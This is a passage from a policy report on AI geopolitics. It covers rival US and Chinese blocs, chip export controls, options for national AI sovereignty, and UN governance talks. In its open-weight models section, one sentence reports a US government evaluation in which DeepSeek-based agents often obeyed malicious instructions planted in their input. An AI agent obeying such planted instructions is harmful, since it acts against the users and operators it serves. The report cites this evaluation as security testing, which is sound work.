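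The two groups' memberships overlap, although PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents them as rival paths, with China offering open and inclusive development and America relying on export controls. Kazakhstan, which borders both Russia and China, helped found the Shanghai organisation in July 2026, less than a month after joining Pax Silica. Some lists also put Singapore in both. Indonesia helped found the Shanghai organisation and is not a member of Pax Silica, but Bean reports that the second phase of the Panama cargo project would include it.

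Members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, have split between the Chinese-led and American-led groups. China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia helped found the Shanghai organisation, while India and the United Arab Emirates signed both American-led declarations. At their 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders called for the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance. They could all agree to that because it didn't commit any of them to either power's technology. China's new organisation in Shanghai is not quite what they asked for.

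Countries can easily belong to both groups when membership only means signing statements, but it is harder when hardware is involved. Norway and Chile have joined Pax Silica and have data centre projects linked to both American and Chinese operators. The November chip rule makes it harder to combine American chips and Chinese customers in one data centre. The owner of a single large data centre may therefore have to choose between them, even if its government can still attend meetings in both Washington and Shanghai.

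### Strains among allies

America and Europe were quarrelling over digital rules before ChatGPT existed. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors, and its Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content, both became law in 2022. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. In December it fined Elon Musk's X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The United States then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed that act, from entering the country.

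AI has given Washington more leverage in this dispute. In August 2025 Trump threatened to impose higher tariffs on, and limit American chip exports to, countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. A few days earlier, the EU had said in a joint trade statement that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The threat was aimed at rules for social media and app stores, but limits on chip exports would have hurt European plans for AI.

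Europe's dependence on American cloud services makes such threats more worrying. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, and European companies about 15%. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. The International Criminal Court decided to move to German open-source office software after its prosecutor lost his Microsoft email account. Office software is much easier to replace than the chips and data centres behind AI.

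A dispute over Greenland didn't stop some European countries from joining Pax Silica. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries for opposing his plans to acquire the island, then withdrew the threat within days. Four of the eight (Sweden, Finland, Norway and Germany) signed the Pax Silica declaration in the next six months. They may not have held the threat against the initiative, or they may have seen from it how much they needed to stay on good terms with Washington.

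#### Nexperia

A dispute over much simpler chips showed how a smaller ally can get caught between the United States and China. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes basic components, many costing a few cents each, for cars and appliances. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on a US trade blacklist. On 29 September 2025 Washington extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's main decisions, because it feared that the Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production to China.

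A Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch months earlier that he would almost certainly have to leave for the company to escape US restrictions. The Dutch government said it had acted for its own reasons, but those reasons and the American warning may both have influenced its decision.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which finish about 70% of its products. Honda had to cut production in North America and European carmakers warned of stoppages. A meeting between Trump and Xi in South Korea, which the Netherlands did not attend, did most to ease the crisis. China relaxed the ban after the meeting, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

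#### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first time the three countries' leaders had sat down together. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026), they committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, said that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The declaration contains nothing about AI, chips or trade. *Takeaways from the historic summit among Trump, Xi and Putin* (Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani, 2026) found more symbolism than substance and noted that the declaration also omits the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

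The point about the court should worry America's allies most. Nearly all EU countries belong to it, and the United States joined their main military adversary in criticising it, for reasons unrelated to AI.

Trump and Xi also met separately. According to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), they had previously agreed to improve communication about AI risks, set up a framework for cutting tariffs by $30 billion, and extend their trade truce. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a new agreement on AI safety, but neither Ng's account nor the three-way declaration mentions one. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that they reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology.

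The American rule against supplying chips for Chinese tenants abroad took effect on the day of the summit. The technological split between the United States and China widened even though relations between their presidents were unusually warm, which suggests that the split no longer depends much on how well the leaders get on.

### What would a deeper split cost?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to model a disruption in Taiwan and the two economies separating.

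The tables can show indirect dependence. Suppose $100 of electronics contains $20 of chips, and $100 of cars contains $10 of electronics plus $3 of chips bought directly. Then $100 of cars depends on $5 of chips, $3 bought directly and $2 inside the electronics. Adding up these direct and indirect amounts across all industries gives a country's exposure. China's figure is probably higher largely because it assembles a large share of the world's electronics. If exposure means a share of each economy, a shock that reduced US output by 1% would reduce China's by 2.7%.

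This kind of calculation normally assumes that companies keep using inputs in the same proportions as when statisticians compiled the tables. That is reasonable for the first months of a crisis, but less so after several years, when companies have redesigned products and found new suppliers. The calculation can also understate the damage from a shortage of cheap parts. Nexperia's components are a tiny part of a car's cost, but Honda couldn't finish cars without them.

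The ratio describes whole economies, so it is of little use for judging which country would lead in AI after such a shock. American developers get nearly all their advanced chips from Taiwan, so losing the island's factories would stop most of the growth in American computing power. Chinese developers already receive far fewer of those chips and have some factories of their own, so China could narrow the gap in AI even if it lost more economic output than the United States.

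In January 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would reduce China's output by 8.9% in the first year and that of the United States by 3.3%, about the same ratio (2.7) as Epoch AI's. For a war, the figures were 16.7% and 6.7%. Bloomberg's estimates also include lost trade and financial panic, so the match may be partly luck, but both sources' estimates imply that China has more to lose economically.

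Estimates of a slower separation vary much more. International Monetary Fund staff estimated in 2023 that splitting world trade into blocs could cost between 0.2% and 7% of world output, depending on how severe the split was and how easily countries adjusted. If technology were split as well, some countries could lose 8% to 12% of their output. In a 2022 study for the WTO, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers also found losses of up to 12% in some regions, with the largest in poorer regions, which would learn less from richer countries' technology. Both studies came too early to include the recent growth in AI.

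The World Bank warns of a "fragmentation doom loop" in AI, in which each country that builds its own systems makes it more expensive for everyone else to do so. Suppose 20 countries of equal size each need access to a full set of AI technology, from chips to applications, which has a fixed cost of $60 billion.

| Arrangement | Cost for each country | Total fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 share one set | $3 billion | $60 billion |
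| Two blocs of ten | $6 billion | $120 billion |
| Every country builds its own | $60 billion | $1,200 billion |

In this example, adding a second bloc doubles the total cost, while national self-sufficiency multiplies it by 20. That helps explain why governments worried about dependence are joining groups rather than simply building alone. A second bloc may be worth the extra cost if the two blocs compete for customers. The poorest countries could still lose, because they can't afford their own system and may have to join whichever bloc will take them.

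### Which of these splits did AI cause?

The disputes over Greenland, Ukraine and the International Criminal Court would probably exist even if AI had stopped improving in 2021. The Nexperia dispute probably would too, since the company's chips go into cars and the rivalry behind the blacklist is older than the AI boom. Europe and America would probably still disagree about platforms, although Washington's threat would have been weaker.

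The tariffs of 2025 also had little to do with AI. If anything, AI limited them, because of the exemptions for chips and servers.

AI was the direct reason for two other changes. Singapore and Brazil had to apply for licences to buy advanced chips, and a European cybersecurity agency was cut off from an American model. Both measures hurt friendly countries, though neither began as a dispute with them.

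Pax Silica grew only partly out of AI. The United States set up the Minerals Security Partnership in 2022 to reduce dependence on China, and NE Global reports that it is still active. AI widened the effort to data centres and models, and brought in countries such as Qatar. Most of Pax Silica's members were American partners before AI became important, so the regrouping largely builds on existing ties.

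## What can countries without frontier AI do?

A government that joins Pax Silica or the Shanghai organisation still has to decide where the models in its country's hospitals, banks and ministries will come from, and what to do if someone cuts them off. Many governments say they want AI sovereignty, which is the ability to obtain, run and govern the AI a country needs without another state or firm being able to stop it. Even the United States and China lack parts of this. Other governments can only choose between strategies, each of which removes one kind of dependence but has drawbacks and leaves other kinds in place.

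| Strategy | Main cost | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National data centres and models | Billions of dollars, land and power | Foreign data centres, and foreign developers if the model is good | Foreign chips | India, the Emirates, the EU |
| Pooled computing power | A share of the above, and some control | Having no reserve in a cut-off | Foreign chips, other members | European countries |
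| Open-weight models run locally | Chips or rented capacity, and engineers | The developer's permission | Chips, and the next release | Singapore |
| Several suppliers | Extra engineering, smaller discounts | Any single company | A government with authority over all of them | Chile, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, for data centres |
| Bargaining with scarce inputs | Lost sales, possible retaliation | None directly, but it can buy better terms | Most of the supply chain | China, Indonesia, Congo |
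| Rules on data | Enforcement, and some lost research | Unpaid use of local data | Chips and models | About 40 countries, and some communities |

### Building at home

India mostly subsidises the use of chips that private companies own. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, pays part of the rent for Indian researchers and start-ups to use a pool of more than 38,000 AI chips. If each chip counts as one H100, Nvidia makes chips with that much computing power in about 15 hours. One of the start-ups, Sarvam, has trained a model with 105 billion parameters for Indian languages. The programme gives India models that nobody can withdraw, but the country still depends on foreign companies for replacement chips.

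Governments that want more than this usually try to attract private data centres with tax breaks or cheap electricity. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), argues that opening them quickly matters more. It models the twelve-year life of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. Opening a year late would cost an American site about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion value, while doubled electricity prices would cost it $441 million. The time from approval to running chips is typically 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

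On these figures, a government could attract investors by approving projects faster, without giving up tax revenue. But some of the delay gives neighbours time to object, which the Anacé in Brazil say they had no proper chance to do. Faster approval also does not change who owns the data centre or supplies its chips.

The Emirates came first in the Carnegie model, which used timelines from before the war with Iran. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long war would move the Emirates down to sixth. The Gulf states have gained large data centres on their own land, but these still depend on American chips and now also need protection from missiles.

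Europe has moved slowly. The European Commission's planned "gigafactories" would each hold around 100,000 AI chips. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building them in June 2025, the month OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, took delivery of its first chips. By December Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, but in June 2026 the Commission still hadn't issued its formal call for proposals. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven gigafactories at a cost of about €30 billion.

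Seven sites that each used as much power as Abilene, a little over 200 megawatts, would use about 1.4 gigawatts in total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, predicts that the world will have about 370 gigawatts of AI compute by 2031, so the gigafactories would supply around 0.4% of it. The forecast predicts that Europe will have about 5%, the same share as now, mostly from other projects. The gigafactories could still be useful to European researchers and small companies by reserving computing time for them.

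Both sources suggest that hosting compute also gives a country leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare it with OPEC's power over oil, and think that taking even a few per cent of the world's compute offline would do real harm. This seems doubtful while supply is growing so fast. Europe 2031 estimates that the world's AI compute grows about 2.2-fold a year. If a bloc with 5% of it shut its data centres, construction elsewhere would make up the loss in less than a month. At the 1.25-fold annual growth that the forecast expects by 2031, this would take nearly three months. The threat would be stronger then, but the bloc would also be shutting down services its own people use.

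### A shared reserve

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to lead a loose coalition of democracies. Members would speed up approval of each other's data centres, invest together in minerals and share research on AI safety. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, Australia solar power, and Norway money from a state fund twice the size of Saudi Arabia's. The coalition would cost members little public money and make them less dependent on China and the Gulf, but they would still depend on the United States, whose technology and leadership the paper calls indispensable.

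García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, worry about dependence on both powers and propose that other countries jointly control a small amount of compute, enough to take over critical work, keep testing and running models, and get through a disruption. The members would still be dependent, but their dependence would be reversible, because a country that can keep its hospitals and tax office running has time to negotiate.

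In the earlier example of a threatened cut-off, a country that could replace 40% of what it lost expected that refusing the demand would cost it $3 billion a year. A reserve that let it replace 80% would reduce that expected cost to $1 billion, so it could refuse many demands it would otherwise have accepted.

Countries that pool a reserve of chips may save little on the chips themselves, because they could all lose access to foreign AI at the same time. Suppose ten countries each need 2,000 chips for essential services, at $50,000 a chip including the building. If only one country needed the reserve at a time, they could share 2,000 chips, and each would pay $10 million. But the American order of June 2026 applied to every foreigner at once. To cover a cut-off like that, the ten would need 20,000 chips and each would pay $100 million, the same as buying its own. They would still save on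 engineers and software, and could put the chips wherever electricity was cheapest.

European countries have bought supercomputers together through EuroHPC since 2018. This is a partial precedent, because they have managed to share machines in normal times but have never had to decide whose hospitals come first in an emergency. Poorer countries have begun to cooperate on a smaller scale. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) mentions a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African initiative that sells AI services in local currencies so that a falling exchange rate doesn't raise the price.

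### Downloading a model

Open-weight models are the cheapest way to use AI without depending on a developer's permission. A ministry can keep a copy, adapt it to local languages and run it without sending anyone's records abroad. The ministry still needs chips, and CIPESA, an African internet policy group, has published a statement noting that even open models often depend on proprietary systems for hosting and distribution. Storing its own copy lets the ministry deal with the distribution problem.

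Singapore's government programme for South-East Asian languages first built its models on open-weight models from Meta and Google. In November 2025 it released a version built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore could switch developers because it had kept its own training data and tests, which would also let it switch back.

The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so avoiding dependence on American companies often means relying on Chinese models. These models avoid some subjects and may have flaws that users can't easily detect. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that agents running on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The Center has an interest in American models doing better, and newer models may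 be better. But any government can run the same kind of test before it installs a model.

The popularity of Chinese models is hard to measure. Third World Network cites an analysis by the think tank RAND in which American chatbots received 93% of visits to the major chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6%. These figures don't count copies of models that companies and governments run themselves.

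A bigger risk is that developers stop releasing open-weight models. The best open-weight models have recently been about four months behind the best closed ones. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and nobody replaced them, a country using their models would be about 16 months behind a year later. An old model would still answer farmers' questions, but it might be useless against attackers with a new one.

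### Suppliers who can't all leave at once

A government can also buy from several companies and keep the ability to switch between them. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of cutting a country off in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25%. If both suppliers are American and the most likely cause is an order from Washington, the chance is close to 5%. A second American supplier therefore protects mainly against high prices and bankruptcy, while a Chinese or European one also protects against a cutoff ordered by Washington.

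*AI's Political Impact* warns that layers from different countries may not work well together and may come with conflicting laws. It recommends having more than one supplier within each layer and requiring their products to be compatible. This takes some engineering time, and the buyer loses some of the discount for buying in bulk. Governments can also easily overestimate their ability to switch, because a ministry doesn't know whether it can move its records to the second supplier until it has done so.

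The cut-off in June was milder than it could have been. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so customers could move to a slightly weaker model from the same company. The government withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). A hospital that could switch models would barely have noticed, but one that had built its software around Fable 5 alone could have lost the use of that software for more than two weeks.

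### Scarce inputs and rules on data

Indonesia and Congo have used limits on raw mineral exports to get factories and higher prices. Countries that make something the AI industry can't easily replace are in a stronger position. Europe 2031 imagines Europe using its place in the chip supply chain to get more American chips, which would help raise its share of the world's compute to 15% by 2031. No European government has tried this, and the dispute over the MATCH Act suggests how angrily the US government might react.

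Data is a weaker bargaining tool, but governments and communities have several ways to control it. Laws that keep data in the country help local courts and regulators, but American authorities can still use a warrant to get records held by an American company. These laws also don't give anyone a share of the profits from using the data.

Community licences can directly address who profits from data. Researchers in South Africa and Kenya wrote the Nwulite Obodo licence, which lets people in developing countries use a dataset freely but requires users in rich countries to share benefits with the community it came from. Te Hiku Media uses its own licence for Māori recordings. These licences bind only people who get the data under their terms, and a community may struggle to prove that a developer trained on its recordings.

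In a data trust, trustees make decisions about data on behalf of everyone it describes. A trustee acting for the three market traders in the earlier example would have refused to sell, because their privacy was worth more to them than their information was to the lender. But a trust needs honest trustees, and a government that appoints them could use the trust to sell its citizens' data more efficiently.

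### Does the pursuit of sovereignty become a trap?

The World Bank warns that programmes to build AI at home can leave developing countries poorer and still dependent. A national data centre usually runs on foreign chips and software, and a small country's chip factory can't make chips as cheaply as established ones. A private developer that meets local opposition can build elsewhere, but a government that has presented the project as a matter of sovereignty has to pay for the delay or publicly abandon the project. National programmes also feed the "fragmentation doom loop" described earlier, in which duplication raises everyone's costs while established companies keep selling chips and software to every country.

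Countries that are short of clinics and teachers have other uses for the money it would take to build their own AI models. AI also gets cheaper so quickly that a government that spent heavily in 2022 to build a model like the first ChatGPT, rather than pay to use one, would have saved very little by 2024.

The World Bank distinguishes between adopting existing AI tools, adapting them to local needs, and advancing the technology by building frontier models. It advises most developing countries to start by adopting tools, expects the largest benefits from adapting them, and considers building frontier models unrealistic for most of these countries in the near future. Many of its recommendations involve "small AI", such as farming advice by voice call for people who can't read or can't afford a smartphone. It also considers reliable electricity and good schools more important than national data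 centres.

The strongest objection to relying on cheap access is that it can be withdrawn. García-Herrero and Dutta add that governments tend to notice how much they rely on AI only after it is part of their software, contracts and purchasing systems. By then, switching is slow. A government that has been cut off can't quickly build backup computing capacity either. By the Carnegie estimates, a data centre takes about two to three and a half years from approval to running chips, provided a supplier is willing to sell the chips.

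Countries may also lose their bargaining power before they need it, if AI and robots let the United States do without Dutch lithography machines, Korean memory chips and foreign customers. García-Herrero and Dutta think time to build alternatives is already running out, though they give no deadline.

These positions overlap. The World Bank's argument is strongest against copying the whole supply chain, which García-Herrero and Dutta also consider hopeless, and the Bank itself recommends open-weight models and coalitions. The two sides disagree about how much computing power a country should own as insurance against a cut-off. Suppose a reserve costs $100 million a year, a cut-off would cost $5 billion, and the reserve would prevent half of that loss. The reserve is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above 4% a year. A country with little AI in its economy would lose much less, so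 the chance would have to be much higher to justify the same reserve.

#### Malawi

Malawi, a small low-income economy in southern Africa, is one place where the Bank's advice works. The American charity Opportunity International has built a chatbot there called Ulangizi, which answers farmers' questions in Chichewa over WhatsApp. It uses the agriculture ministry's manual and an OpenAI model. Field workers with smartphones help farmers who don't have one.

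If a million farmers each asked an AI model two questions a week, at 2,000 tokens per exchange, they would use 208 billion tokens a year. A model like the first ChatGPT cost $0.07 per million tokens in late 2024, so the annual bill would be about $15,000. A better model would cost more, but a server with eight advanced chips costs around $300,000 before power and staff, enough to pay those fees for about twenty years. A 100-megawatt data centre would use roughly a fifth of Malawi's generating capacity, and most Malawians have no electricity at home.

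Renting therefore makes sense, even though it leaves the service dependent on OpenAI, a phone network and Meta, which owns WhatsApp. The June 2026 order would hardly have affected the service, because the restricted models were far more capable than it needs. Malawi could prepare for losing access at low cost by storing an open-weight model that it has tested in Chichewa and arranging to run it in another African country if necessary. It should also keep its farm advisers, because losing the chatbot would do much more harm if the government had dismissed them to save money.

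Malawi's harder problem is that many people there can't use AI at all, and more sovereignty over AI would do little for them. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet.

#### South Korea

South Korea has much more to lose from a cut-off and much more to bargain with. Its companies design chips, cars and ships, and defending their networks may require the newest models. It is also one of the few countries outside the United States and China that can train a fairly strong model of its own. In 2025 the government chose five teams to compete to build one. In January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, one of the favourites, because Naver's model contained a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Excluding such components made the models more Korean, but it also prevented the teams from saving money by using good parts that anyone can download.

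Korea can obtain advanced chips for now, but it lacks large data centres. Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to supply more than 260,000 chips to Korean companies and the government. Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no large AI cluster operating in the country, and estimate that a new one takes 40 months, 16 more than in the United States. If delay cost as much in Korea as in their American example, the extra 16 months would cost a 100-megawatt site more than $700 million. Connecting sites to the grid faster would probably help Korea more than another subsidy.

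South Korea's best bargaining tool is high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia needs for its AI chips. Two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply. Korea could hardly threaten to withhold it, because chips are its largest export and American troops help defend it. But SK Hynix and Samsung could ask for something besides money in their long-term contracts, such as guaranteed deliveries of AI chips to Korean data centres. They should probably ask soon, because the American company Micron makes the same kind of memory and is expanding, and Chinese producers are trying to catch up.

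For Malawi, the gains from renting AI from abroad clearly outweigh the risk. South Korea has good reason to pay for a reserve of chips, a domestic model somewhat worse than the best, and several foreign suppliers.

### What could the leaders offer?

The United States, China and their companies could remove some of the risk themselves, for example by limiting when they may cut off civilian services. Sanctions provide a precedent. In December 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, so that banks would stop blocking payments for food and medicine. A similar rule for AI could protect hospitals, schools and water companies, or require a year's notice before a supplier leaves.

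Such a rule would be hard to write for the most capable models, which can help attackers as well as hospitals. A guarantee could instead cover models that have been on the market for a year. In June the US government left Anthropic's older models unrestricted, so it might give up little by offering this guarantee.

Countries that lead in AI could also share compute. One per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 was about 220,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times as much as India's programme offers. Universities and companies in poorer countries could use it for free, but the government of the country hosting it could shut it down.

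Sharing AI companies' profits would help people who lose their jobs, even in countries that use little AI. In 2020 the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. A company might, for example, pledge 1% of its yearly profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of any profits above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so a company with $2 trillion in profits would owe about $171 billion, compared with the roughly $212 billion that rich countries gave in foreign aid in 2024. No company earns close to $2 trillion today, so the pledge is easy to sign because it would cost almost nothing now, but it is hard to test whether a company would keep it.

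### What governments agreed in New Delhi and Geneva

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the fourth global AI summit and the first in a developing country. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers of its declaration, including the United States, China and the European Union. They "take note of" a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a "voluntary and non-binding framework" for access to basic AI resources. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. AI companies separately made voluntary commitments to share anonymised figures on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. None of these commitments guarantees access to chips or models. India itself gained more. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes a $200 billion boost to the country.

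The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found agreement. The first is that AI could do much for development if countries build skills and institutions as well as gaining access. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation. The third is that governments must protect human rights, especially those of children, and the fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone.

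They agreed less about rights than this suggests. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, notes that the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned human rights in their statements, but the Group of 77 (G77), which represents developing countries at the UN, didn't. Uruguay also delivered the G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), so it took both approaches. The scholars think access to technology is the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could produce real commitments.

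A UN scientific panel of 40 independent experts presented a preliminary report that it had completed in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Chatham House's summary of the findings says that the world has more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, most of them voluntary and many run by companies, but lacks reliable ways to evaluate AI agents. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) criticise the panel and the Dialogue for seldom identifying who was responsible for the harms they described. They also note that the United States either stayed away from the Dialogue or remained at its edges.

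Chatham House describes a plan to link existing initiatives in a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Costa Rica suggested that countries could agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible ways to report incidents. This would help a small company in Kenya sell to several countries without repeating every test, but such an agreement can't bind the United States or China. The second Dialogue is due to meet in New York in May 2027.

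Developing countries had asked for much more. The G77 wants technology on concessional terms and easier access to finance. The South Centre, an organisation of developing-country governments, called in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) for a Global Fund on AI and for treating national training data as a sovereign resource.

Two networks of civil society groups went further in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They want an end to what they call AI extractivism, action against corporate impunity, and data rules that produce fairness between countries. They would also apply the principle from climate agreements that all countries share responsibility but rich ones must do more. Their most concrete proposal is a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory,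 with a central hub and a network of research centres open to developing countries. CADE reports that they also want communities to control data that isn't personal, such as records of local crops or soils.

The co-chairs' summary supports investment in general terms but does not create a fund, a laboratory or a right to payment. Aneja and Gupta question the assumption that more access to AI is always good, which the UN and many governments share. A country that gets cheap AI for its police before its courts can restrain them may be worse off.

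### Would early promises hold?

Leading countries might find it easiest to promise a share of AI's benefits before they have them. They wouldn't have to share anything until later, and a government that isn't sure of staying ahead may want rules that would protect its own people if it fell behind. Once its lead is large, it no longer has that reason to make the promise. It would also have the least to fear from breaking an earlier promise when other countries needed it most.

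The history of similar promises is discouraging. In 2020 governments set up COVAX to share Covid-19 vaccines fairly, and it planned to deliver two billion doses in 2021. India, home of its largest supplier, stopped exports that spring to deal with its own outbreak, while rich countries bought doses ahead of everyone else. COVAX delivered less than half of that number. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In both cases some governments acted in good faith, but the countries relying on the promise had no way to enforce it.

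Promises are safer if the benefit is delivered early. If South Korea thinks a promise has a 40% chance of being kept, 100,000 chips promised for later are worth no more to it than 40,000 delivered now. Chips in a Korean data centre keep working after a dispute, and no one can recall a downloaded model. Shares in AI companies might also survive a dispute, because a government that confiscated foreigners' shares would frighten the investors it needs to fund more data centres. All three still lose value over time, because the chips age, the model falls behind newer ones, and a leading country with enough robots might stop needing foreign investors.

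Legal commitments help most when courts can enforce them and the exceptions are narrow. Most trade agreements let a government suspend its obligations on national security grounds, and Washington gave national security as its reason for restricting Mythos. A guarantee of access with the same exception would not have prevented the EU's cybersecurity agency from losing access in June 2026.
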